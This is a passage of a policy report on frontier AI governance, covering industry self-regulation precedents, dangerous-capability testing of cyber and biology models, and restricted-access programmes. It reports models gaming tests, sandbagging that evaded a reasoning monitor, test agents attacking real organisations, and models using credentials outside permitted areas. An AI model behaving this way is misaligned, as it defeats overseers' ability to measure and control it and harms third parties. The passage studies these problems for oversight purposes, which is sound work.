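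The National Commission thought INPO had helped make plants safer. Emergency reactor shutdowns had become much rarer, and a collective measure of radiation accidents had fallen by a factor of six since the 1980s. It is hard to say how much INPO contributed, because every operator belonged to it, and the NRC and the insurer were pressing for improvement at the same time. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticized some INPO inspections as too lenient and has asked whether an institute paid by the industry can be impartial.

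Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, recently told the journalist Camacho (2026) that INPO's reviews are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". In *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman*, Camacho also reports that INPO has a problem with newcomers. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. Meanwhile, recent and proposed changes reduce the NRC's baseline inspection hours by 38%, according to its *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The NRC justifies this partly by the industry's better performance. The next few years may therefore show how well INPO works with new kinds of companies and less government inspection.

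AI developers resemble the nuclear operators in some ways: there are few of them at the frontier, they know more than any regulator, and an accident at one could bring restrictions on all. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, argue from nuclear power and aviation that industry bodies can make good use of this expertise. But King and Lenox note that regulation had reduced competition between nuclear operators. An operator could share its methods with another, or spend more on safety, without losing customers. AI developers have much more to lose by sharing methods or spending more on safety.

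### Screening of DNA orders

DNA synthesis companies make genetic material to order, mostly for ordinary research. A customer could try to order parts of a dangerous virus, so many companies check the requested sequence and the customer's identity. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of companies founded in 2009, requires its members to make these checks. It has estimated that its members account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Companies outside the consortium can decide whether to screen, and those that don't can be cheaper and faster, because screening costs money and delays orders.

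Here, as with the release of AI models, the least careful supplier matters most, because a customer refused by one company can try another. Members' own screening has also been unreliable. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 companies, including some consortium members, had filled test orders that good screening should have stopped. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an opinion article in The Scientist, concludes that screening needs to become compulsory and technically better, partly because AI tools could help people disguise their orders.

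The US government first tried to use its position as a customer, through a 2024 framework that told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. The framework left out privately funded buyers. A later executive order asked officials to add enforcement and plan for covering the rest of the market, according to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. On 29 January 2026, Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill to make screening compulsory (summarised in Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). It has a Democratic co-sponsor, Amy Klobuchar, and is supported by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

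The bill would apply to any company, American or foreign, that sells synthetic DNA to American customers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. Companies would face audits and surprise test orders. PolicyRisk's tracking page, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, gives maximum fines of $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations, and lists the bill as introduced but not passed. California is considering similar rules for companies in the state, but customers could avoid them by ordering from elsewhere.

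For AI, a rule modelled on the bill would cover every developer that serves American customers, wherever it is based. The rule could work for models that run on a company's own servers, because the company can refuse each request, as a DNA supplier can refuse an order. It would do much less about open-weight models, which users can run without a supplier.

### The 90-day norm in software

In the 1990s, people who reported a software flaw to the software's maker often got no reply, or a threat of legal action. Some began to publish flaws on public mailing lists without warning. This forced companies to act, but it also revealed unpatched flaws to attackers. Coordinated disclosure, which starts with a private report, developed as a compromise. It needed a time limit because a company could otherwise ask for secrecy and never fix the flaw. In 2000 the CERT Coordination Center, a security group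 at Carnegie Mellon University, adopted a limit of 45 days.

The 90-day limit owes much of its influence to Project Zero, a security research team that Google set up in 2014. The team gave every software maker 90 days to fix a flaw and then published it, whether or not a patch was ready. In January 2015 it published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft planned to release the fix. Microsoft complained publicly that this put its customers at risk. Google kept the deadline, but soon added up to 14 days for companies that had a fix scheduled. By Project Zero's own count, software makers had met the deadline for about 96% of the flaws it had reported by mid-2019. Many other researchers and companies now use the 90-day limit.

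No law imposed this deadline, but it worked because the person who found the flaw could enforce it. In the inequality from the theory of promises, the chance of detection, q, was close to 1, because the finder knew whether a patch had come out. The penalty, S, was public embarrassment and a greater risk of attack. The finder could impose it without anyone's agreement, so the software maker did not have to join or promise anything. Google could also withstand legal threats that might have silenced a lone researcher.

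Enforcing the norm meant publishing unpatched flaws, which exposed the makers' customers, who had done nothing wrong. The norm also never bound people who sell flaws to criminals or governments. And it depends on maintainers fixing flaws about as fast as others report them, which is harder now that AI models find so many.

Outsiders have similar power over an AI model on general sale. They can test its safeguards, report a weakness privately and publish if the developer does nothing. They usually cannot test a restricted model. They also cannot know whether the developer gave access to an unsuitable customer or ignored a worrying result unless an evaluator or employee tells them.

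### What separated success from failure

One of the two more successful arrangements relied on private inspections and the other on publication. But in both, someone with reliable information could penalize companies for a breach, and companies could not easily avoid this by staying out of the arrangement. The table compares these two with the other two arrangements and with the current position of AI developers.

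| Case | How a breach comes to light | What it costs | Who can stay outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear operators | Regular inspections by experts | Higher premiums, lost jobs, possible shutdown | Almost no operator, though new reactor companies may |
| Software makers | The finder already has the evidence | Publication of the flaw | Few makers whose products researchers can study |
| Chemical companies | Self-assessment, with certification from 2005 | Mostly peer pressure | Any company that leaves the association |
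| DNA synthesis companies | Test orders, when someone places them | Bad publicity and perhaps lost federally funded customers | Any company that sells to privately funded buyers |
| AI developers | Company reports, chosen evaluators, and public tests of released models | Mostly bad publicity | Any developer, including those that publish open weights |

AI developers are closer to the chemical and DNA companies on all three counts. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, includes every major frontier laboratory except xAI, according to the law and security publication Lawfare. But the forum lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. Lawfare proposes FINRA, which writes binding rules for American stockbrokers under federal supervision, as a model. RAND, a research institute, has outlined several options for AI security based on rules in other industries, from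 government-enforced standards to an industry consortium that certifies its members.

The National Commission's inquiry into the Deepwater Horizon disaster gives a further reason to doubt purely voluntary schemes. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked on offshore oil and gas installations was more than four times as high in US waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. The inquiry attributed this to differences in safety culture and regulation. The main US trade group had written many of the industry's safety standards while lobbying against stricter regulation, and an industry representative told the inquiry that those standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator". The inquiry also described a US programme that from 2004 left large investment banks to assess their own risks. The head of the agency running it ended it in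 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

These comparisons rest on only a few cases, which researchers chose after the results were known. INPO is famous because it seems to have worked, and schemes that quietly failed are less likely to be written about. INPO also had inspections, insurance, limited competition and a strong regulator all at once, so it is impossible to tell from its record which of them mattered most or whether AI developers could do without one. Most of these industries also had years to correct their mistakes. Responsible Care took about 15 years to require outside certification, while an AI developer may have only months before a rival has a similar model.

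## How developers test for dangerous capabilities

Developers do not have to report dangerous capabilities the way factories have to report emissions, so outsiders learn about these capabilities mostly from tests that developers run on their own products. Restricted-access release depends on these tests because a developer will not restrict a dangerous capability it fails to detect.

The leading American developers follow roughly the same steps. They describe a threat and decide how capable a model would have to be to make that threat much worse. They test a version of the model without its safeguards, give it tools and plenty of computing time, and compare it with human experts. Then they allow for what the tests may have missed and decide whether to release the model.

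### From a threat to a threshold

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes these steps for the company's flagship model of September 2026. In cybersecurity, OpenAI worries about three disasters: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, disruption of industrial equipment or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in to international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. For each, it judges whether Astra would reduce the skill, time or money an attacker needs. It looks at whole campaigns as well as single requests, because attackers can split a harmful job into steps that look harmless and spread them over several accounts. It also considers attacks that a model starts without being asked.

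In biology, OpenAI considers a novice trying to make a known pathogen and an expert trying to make a new one. It thinks a novice would mainly lack hands-on laboratory skill, so its tests for the novice threat focus on practical troubleshooting. If OpenAI is wrong about what holds novices back, the scores will be a poor measure of the danger. Outsiders cannot easily check this assumption because OpenAI shares its detailed scenarios only with selected experts, to avoid helping attackers.

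Safety frameworks set capability thresholds for these threats, and the table paraphrases the main ones. OpenAI defined its High level for cybersecurity in a post on cyber resilience, and Anthropic restated its two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, in September 2026. The Google entries come from the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. "Hardened" systems have added defences against attack.

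| Area | Level | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | OpenAI High | Give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat |
| | OpenAI Critical | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process without human help |
| | Anthropic CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
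| | Anthropic CB-2 | Significantly help skilled teams to cause damage far beyond that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19 |
| | Google, uplift level 1 | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add to the expected harm on a severe scale |
| Cybersecurity | OpenAI High | Develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions |
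| | OpenAI Critical | Develop zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
| | Anthropic Tier 2 | Run cyber operations entirely by itself, developing new means of attack and adapting to keep its access |
| | Google, uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add to the expected harm on a severe scale |

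OpenAI and Anthropic have similar biology levels, with the lower one covering known threats and the upper one covering new or much worse ones. The cybersecurity levels are harder to compare because the two companies define them differently. OpenAI has rated its best models Critical, while Anthropic has judged that Mythos 5.2, its strongest model for security work, falls short of Tier 2, but these ratings do not show that OpenAI's models are more dangerous. Google's levels depend on harm, so its testers also have to estimate what attackers would do with the model's help.

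All of these definitions leave room for interpretation, so two careful testers with the same results could disagree about what counts as "meaningful" help or "many" systems.

### Testing without safeguards

A publicly available model refuses many dangerous requests, so testing that version would measure its safeguards as well as its ability. Developers therefore switch off the filters around the model, and for some tests they use a "helpful-only" version designed to rarely refuse.

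Refusals can distort the results even then. When OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about practical problems in making biological weapons, Astra scored 63%, below the experts' 80%, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. Astra would probably have got some of those questions wrong, so its real ability lies in between. OpenAI uses the higher figure to be safe. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, leaves out refused questions, which works well only if they are about as difficult as the rest.

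The model also needs suitable tools. In OpenAI's most demanding cybersecurity tests, Astra had the target's source code, standard tools for studying software, web access, and up to 64 additional copies of itself to share the work. Some attempts lasted more than a day, so a tester who stopped after an hour could have concluded that the model was harmless. OpenAI describes its scores as a lower bound because longer attempts, better instructions or further training might bring out abilities its testers did not see.

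### What the cybersecurity tests measure

ExploitGym, a public test with 869 challenges, measures whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit. The model gets the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It must then take control of a copy of the program on another machine and retrieve a secret code. A second AI system checks that the model used the intended flaw. Partial progress earns no credit. Of the challenges, 502 involve ordinary programs written in C or C++, 186 involve the Linux kernel and 181 involve V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code on web pages.

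OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work, scored 48.5%, and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Cyber scored 32.1%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 solved 341 challenges, or 39%, according to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, which notes that some of the challenges are impossible. The gap between the two companies' scores may partly reflect how each ran the test, since a model usually solves more challenges when it is allowed to write more text.

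Anthropic's rediscovery test measures how well a model finds flaws, not how well it exploits them. It covers 1,829 vulnerabilities that other people had already found and published. Help Net Security reported that Mythos 5.2, the restricted model, found 89.6% of them and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3%. However, Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) points to a footnote in which Anthropic says the two are roughly level on its other evaluations. A model may also have read about the published flaws in training, which is a drawback of using them as test material.

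Both of these tests break hacking into separate tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, also tests whether a model can put the tasks together. In its simulated attack on a company network, a model has to complete 32 steps, from first entry to full control. Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and a newer version finished it in 6 of 10. With only ten attempts each, the difference could easily be luck, and it matters less than the fact that either version finished at all. However, nobody defended the simulated network, so the result applies best to poorly protected organisations.

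### What the biology tests measure

To decide whether a model reaches its High level in biology, OpenAI compares the model's scores on four written tests with those of scientists who answered the same questions. On three of the tests, the model has to match a score that about 80% of the scientists fell below. On the fourth, which tests tacit knowledge, it has to match the score earned by combining the scientists' most common answer to each question.

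| Test | Questions | Expert mark | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published lab procedures | 108 | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Hidden know-how | 60 | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 156 | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Astra passed three of the four marks once OpenAI adjusted for refusals, and OpenAI treated it as High. The expert marks are rough guides, because one is based on 12 scientists and another on 19, and a different group might have produced higher or lower marks.

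To test for the Critical level, OpenAI gives the model unpublished laboratory data and scores its predictions about results it has not seen. Astra scored below the threshold in all four tests that OpenAI now uses. In one, it predicted how well variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy would assemble. Its predictions correlated with the real results at 0.528, below the threshold of 0.600 and almost the same as its predecessor's 0.529. OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary and based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

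SecureBio found more cause for concern in a test of whether a model could help someone get past the screening of DNA orders. The helpful-only version of Astra barely improved on its predecessor's overall score, but it gave the first answer that SecureBio had ever awarded full marks. The reviewers were unsure whether the idea in that answer would work in practice.

Written tests cannot show whether a novice with AI help would succeed in a laboratory. To test this directly, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models or the internet alone on tasks that together resemble part of the process of making a virus. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with about five in the internet-only group (6.6%). The trial therefore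 found no sign that AI helped people complete the core tasks, but so few people in either group succeeded that it could not rule out a moderate benefit.

The trial used models from mid-2025, which were much weaker than Astra. Its main lesson for later models is that high scores on written questions may not carry over to the laboratory. OpenAI says further laboratory studies could change its rating of Astra.

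Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, quoted by thezvi, reports a newer exercise in which teams used the model on research problems, including one on viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants who worked on the virus problem, 13 said they could not have finished it in the 16 hours available without the model. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were. The exercise suggests that Mythos 5.2 saves experts a lot of time on reading and analysis, but it is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because it relies on people's guesses about what would have happened without the model.

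### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

OpenAI rated Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI, that model could find vulnerabilities and write parts of exploits, but in tests it could not attack a hardened target from start to finish by itself. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of new test results. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

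One reason was Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a test based on 41 known flaws in V8. Astra's training data probably included information about some of these flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used another published flaw from its training data. OpenAI therefore also tested Astra on a new version, built from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra took control of the target much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two zero-days, which OpenAI reported to the software's maintainers.

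OpenAI's staff then tested Astra on a widely used browser and operating system, both hardened. They watched for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the work. After 29 hours, Astra had an exploit that broke out of the browser and ran commands on the computer. The experts noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the normal protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control in less than 12 hours.

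Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for hacking ability, got more mixed results. In its test on real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

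These findings may be compatible, because the targets were different and OpenAI may have given Astra more time and help. But they show that the rating was a judgement. The first condition for Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI reported success against two in its own expert-led tests. OpenAI chose the more cautious rating even though it meant extra safeguards and a delay, which is some evidence that its framework affects what it does. The rating also advertised a very capable product, and Willison made a similar point about Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview.

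OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI rated it Critical, up from High for GPT-5.6 Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber is a version of Astra and does better than Astra on most security tasks, so a lower rating would have been hard to justify.

### Allowing for error and deciding on release

Testing always misses something, so a developer that acts only when a model has clearly crossed a threshold will sometimes act too late. Google's framework therefore sets an "alert threshold" below the dangerous level, meant to give warning before a model reaches it. In its August announcement, OpenAI similarly tightened security around Astra as soon as it could not rule out the Critical level.

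The size of this margin can determine whether a developer treats a threshold as crossed, as Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows. Anthropic's policy calls for stronger measures if AI doubles the company's rate of progress in AI development. In its system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said it believed that using the model internally did not have this effect. thezvi objects that the available estimate was a speedup of 1.88 times, with a plausible range of 1.62 to 2.28. About a third of the repeated calculations gave 2 or more, so anyone who required confidence that the model was below the threshold would have treated the threshold as crossed. The day after the release, Anthropic acknowledged in an investor filing that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected from future models.

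Crossing a threshold does not usually stop a release. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after confirming its Critical rating, because it had concluded that its safeguards were good enough. Its staff write an internal report on the safeguards, a Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. The most advanced cybersecurity functions went first to a small group of testers (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*). OpenAI itself made both the rating, which determined what protections Astra needed, and the separate judgement that those protections were good enough for release.

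### How far to trust the results

Developers choose the tests, run most of them and interpret the scores, and they also profit from releasing the model. The usual remedy for this conflict of interest is outside testing before release. Irregular, SecureBio and AISI tested Astra. AISI, Frontier Design and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, tested the model behind Mythos 5.2. These groups can contradict a developer. For example, Irregular did not see Astra defeat a fully hardened target, which qualifies OpenAI's claims.

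Outside testers depend on the developer for access and time. AISI examined whether Astra could hide its intentions from the systems that monitor it, but ran out of time to test this while Astra was carrying out tasks. Summaries of Astra's reasoning, which AISI needed, were also missing for up to 80% of some long simulated attacks. METR received an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. That may have made its test more cautious, but METR did not test the final product. None of these testers could block a release. Outside testing makes a false claim riskier for a developer, but it falls short of the independent inspections that INPO carries out at nuclear plants.

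A test also stops being useful once models get nearly everything right, because it can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. OpenAI has retired two of its older cybersecurity tests for this reason and may retire two of its four biology tests for the High level. Replacements may not last long. When OpenAI introduced a new test of reverse-engineering programs without their source code, Astra solved 99.2% of it within four attempts. Developers can instead test models on real software, which always has more flaws to find, but those results are harder to compare from one model to the next. Each change of test also makes it harder for outsiders to follow a trend.

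A badly designed test can give away its answers. In one of OpenAI's retired biology tests, the model had to find working proteins without knowing how many each group contained. Some early versions of the model worked out from the phrase "single_true" in the test's settings that there was only one. OpenAI discovered this by reading records of the model's work, which outsiders rarely see.

A more serious problem is that models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. Help Net Security reported that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic accepts that this makes the models' behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or deliberately do badly so that its developer underestimates its capabilities.

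OpenAI checked whether it would notice the second kind of deception. It told Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a system that monitored its written reasoning caught less than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers. The same system caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so this is not evidence that it hides its abilities by choice. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that did. Developers can look for other signs of deception, and Anthropic also studies models' internal workings and reviews how they behave in everyday use at the company. These checks help, but a low score is now weaker evidence of safety than it was when models could not tell that they were being tested. High scores are less affected, because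 a model cannot fake a working exploit.

thezvi agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but complains that outsiders cannot tell what result would have changed the company's mind. He has the same complaint about Tier 2 in cybersecurity. OpenAI publishes numerical thresholds for its biology tests, which makes the company easier to criticise. But it calls them "indicative", and a model that passes one does not automatically receive the higher rating. A strict numerical rule, however, would let a developer avoid the higher rating by training a model to score just below the threshold. A reasonable compromise would be for developers to publish, before testing, which results would lead them to a higher rating, and to explain any departure afterwards.

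### Accidents during testing

To find out what a model can do, developers have to run it without its normal safeguards and tell it to attack targets. In several of these tests in 2026, the attacks reached real organisations.

The largest accident affected Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that someone had attacked its systems a few days earlier. On 20 July OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own AI agents, which had been taking the ExploitGym test. Fried reported that OpenAI's safeguards for public use were off as part of the testing procedure. On 26 August METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test would score them.

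On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic had not released. The earliest incident happened in April, about three months before the disclosure. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, as Reuters noted in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Anthropic also raised its assessment of the risk from its models acting against instructions, from "very low" to "low".

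In both companies' accidents, a containment failure turned a test into a real attack. OpenAI later ran tests and believes, based on the results, that its normal safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. This is reassuring about the product on sale, but it doesn't make testing safer because testers need those safeguards off. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the accident and the early results for Astra had made better containment more urgent, and it paused some training while it improved its controls.

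Both companies now measure how often their models go outside a task. OpenAI turned the hardest ExploitGym challenges into a test of whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of attempts and Astra in none. In a later version of the test, GPT-6 Cyber failed to leave an off-limits service alone in 0.07% of attempts. Anthropic placed its models in more than 1,800 situations with deliberately weak containment. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the permitted area in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

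This is a large improvement if it carries over to real use. Some of the improvement may come from models that have learned to recognise this kind of test, so containment still has to work when a model misbehaves. Outside testers also need effective containment, since they may run a dangerous model on computers the developer does not control. In August OpenAI said it would give them a list of recommended security controls for higher-risk tests.

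## How access is restricted and how well the controls hold

A developer that restricts a model has to control who can use it and what they can use it for. OpenAI and Anthropic check the identity and purpose of people who want more access, and they filter users' requests. If an impostor passes the checks, the filters can still limit the damage. But attackers and professional defenders often need the same help, so both companies loosen the filters most for the users they have checked most thoroughly.

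### One request at three levels of access

In May 2026, OpenAI compared its access levels using a request about CVE-2025-55182, a published flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. The user asked for a proof of concept (a short exploit that demonstrates a flaw) and a file documenting it.

GPT-5.5 would not write the exploit for an ordinary user. Either a filter flagged the conversation and showed the user how to apply for access, or the model offered an alternative, such as a scanner that finds vulnerable versions of the software. When Fable 5.2's classifiers block a cybersecurity request, Anthropic sends it to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security. Opus 4.8 is less capable and has its own cybersecurity safeguards, so the user may get a weaker answer or a refusal.

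A verified defender got the exploit and a test server, and was offered a patched version for comparison. The defender could then check that the patch worked without touching anyone else's system. OpenAI's filters still blocked verified defenders from getting help with stealing passwords, hiding inside a network or breaking into other people's systems.

Penetration testers, whom organisations hire to break into their systems and report how they did it, also need to attack live systems. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber would help with that. It wrote a program to look for the flaw at a web address given by the user, exploit the flaw and record the results. In the demonstration, it ran the program only on a test server.

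A request to attack a live address would look the same whether the address belonged to a client or a victim, so the developer usually has to rely on what it knows about the person asking.

The boundaries between levels are also less clear than the example suggests. In OpenAI's current rules, the lower tier covers checking that a patch works, while the higher tier covers writing proof-of-concept exploits. A defender's request for an exploit to check a patch fits both. Anthropic similarly separates "validation" of flaws from "exploit development". Approved users may discover where the line is only when a filter stops them, and both companies warn that filters can block permitted work too.

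### Checks on people and organisations

OpenAI started its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 and now calls it Daybreak. It has two tiers, Blue for defensive work and Red for authorised attacks. Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must have a paid plan, pass an identity check and own a hardware security key, a small physical device that confirms a login. OpenAI also turns off passwords and login codes sent by email or text message. These login rules protect against account theft, since a thief would gain the defender's permissions.

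Meeting these requirements does not guarantee approval, nor does a purchase or contract. OpenAI also considers the intended use, the risk and how much the applicant could contribute to cybersecurity more widely. Even after approval, the looser safeguards stay off until someone enables them. In a company, an administrator chooses which staff or projects can use them. This makes a company less likely to accidentally connect a permissive model to its public chatbot, which the rules forbid.

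Organisations with Red access need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's strongest security model. Software can call the model only from approved internet addresses, so someone who stole a customer's login details could not simply use them from another network.

Anthropic used to run two schemes. Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to Mythos, and the original Cyber Verification Program loosened the safeguards on Anthropic's other models. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 6 October, announced a single programme with three tiers. The lowest tier, Defense Access, is open to individuals, who may have to show photo identification and take a live selfie.

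Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out stricter requirements for Red Team Access. A penetration-testing firm must show one recognised proof of its work, such as an accreditation or recent credit for finding a published flaw. A smaller firm without such proof can apply if it has been in business for at least a year, has two certified testers and can show a recent contract, test report or client reference. An in-house team, which tests its own organisation's systems by attacking them, must confirm that someone with authority over those systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applicants for the top tier, Specialized Access, which covers attacks on systems such as power grids and flight software.

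The table compares the two programmes' rules as they stood in late 2026.

| | OpenAI: Daybreak | Anthropic: Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive work | Blue | Defense Access |
| Penetration testing and exploit development | Red | Red Team Access |
| Most restricted level | Red with separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber | Specialized Access |
| Individual applicants | Blue only | Defense Access only |
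| Strongest models with looser safeguards | Astra and the Cyber models, in Red only | Mythos 5.2, in every tier, with safeguards that depend on the tier |
| Approved users per organisation | Administrators choose | No default limit for Defense, 75 for Red Team, 25 for Specialized |
| Serving outside customers | Not covered; there is a separate partner programme | Needs separate approval for each service or product |
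| Keeping no records of use | Not included with approval | Only for organisations with an exemption |

In April 2026, only about 50 organisations could use Mythos Preview. By December, an independent researcher with a paid plan could apply to use the stronger Mythos 5.2 and might get an answer in two days, although with much stricter filters than a testing firm would get. Anthropic now relies less on limiting who can use the model and more on controlling what each user can do with it.

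Some of the checks depend on the applicant's honesty. Organisations that want Red Team Access must "attest" that they have certain protections, including background checks and control over staff devices. This is closer to the self-assessment that chemical companies used under Responsible Care than to INPO's inspections of nuclear plants. Anthropic can enforce some other rules itself. For example, if an organisation exceeds its user limit on Anthropic's developer platform, all its teams there lose their special access until it is back within the limit.

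Anthropic bars some activities in every tier, including mass destruction of data, attacks that overwhelm a service with traffic, physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also bars any request that states a malicious purpose, though a competent attacker would not reveal that purpose.

### Who gets to decide

These programmes give AI companies some influence over who can defend themselves best. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued in June that security firms had long competed on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also depended on access to models. Some of these firms sell products that compete with the AI companies' own security tools, so refusing them access could have commercial effects even if the reasons were sound.

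The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gave several reasons for turning an organisation down: Anthropic may be unable to verify it, its main business may not be defence, or its government could force it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police, because they may pass the capability on or use it for something else.

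All of these are understandable, but they leave a lot to Anthropic's judgement. Two similar firms in different countries could get different answers because of laws that neither can change. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, with better evidence if it has any, but Anthropic decides that application too.

### Why Fable and Mythos are the same model

Anthropic sells one model as both Fable and Mythos, with different filters, so the public can use nearly all of the model's abilities outside cybersecurity and biology. If Anthropic had instead trained a weaker model for the public and kept a stronger one for vetted users, the public would have had a less capable model in other fields too, as it did when OpenAI first published only smaller versions of GPT-2.

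The filters seem to reduce performance only slightly in other fields. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks, while Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The filters limit Fable's usefulness much more for a security researcher whose job is to write exploits, because they block that work on purpose.

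Developers can change filters more easily than they can change a model, but filters leave the model's dangerous ability in place. Someone who gets past them can use everything the model can do, which is more than they would get by defeating a weaker model's safeguards.

Anthropic seemed to change its mind quickly about whether filters could be good enough. On 2 June 2026, it wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos generally, but a week later it launched Fable 5 to the public. In June, Anthropic described the challenge as making safeguards that were both strong and precise. One explanation for the launch is that Fable 5's filters could be less precise, because they blocked dual-use cybersecurity work even when it was legitimate and Anthropic sent people who needed such help to its vetted programmes. That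 explanation fits the later changes, most of which have made the filters more precise or opened the vetted programmes to more people.

Google took the simpler course with Gemini 4 Argon in September 2026 and kept the whole model from the public at first.

Biology has its own safeguards and its own access scheme, the Life Sciences Verification Program. When Fable's classifiers block a biology request, Opus 5 takes over. Even a firm with Specialized Access for hacking power grids meets the normal biology filters, because cybersecurity approval doesn't lift them. These filters can hold back valuable work. Mediasat reported that Mythos 5.2 developed a way to predict the structure of virus shells that carry gene therapies into the body, and modelled 28 of 34 shells accurately. A public filter on virus research would probably block some work of this kind, so approved access matters for biologists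 too.

### Giving people the result but not the model

Some defenders do not need direct access to a dangerous model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the greatest risk because it lets users try to steer the model towards harmful work. Users have much less opportunity to do this if a product runs the model in the background and returns only a patch or a security alert.

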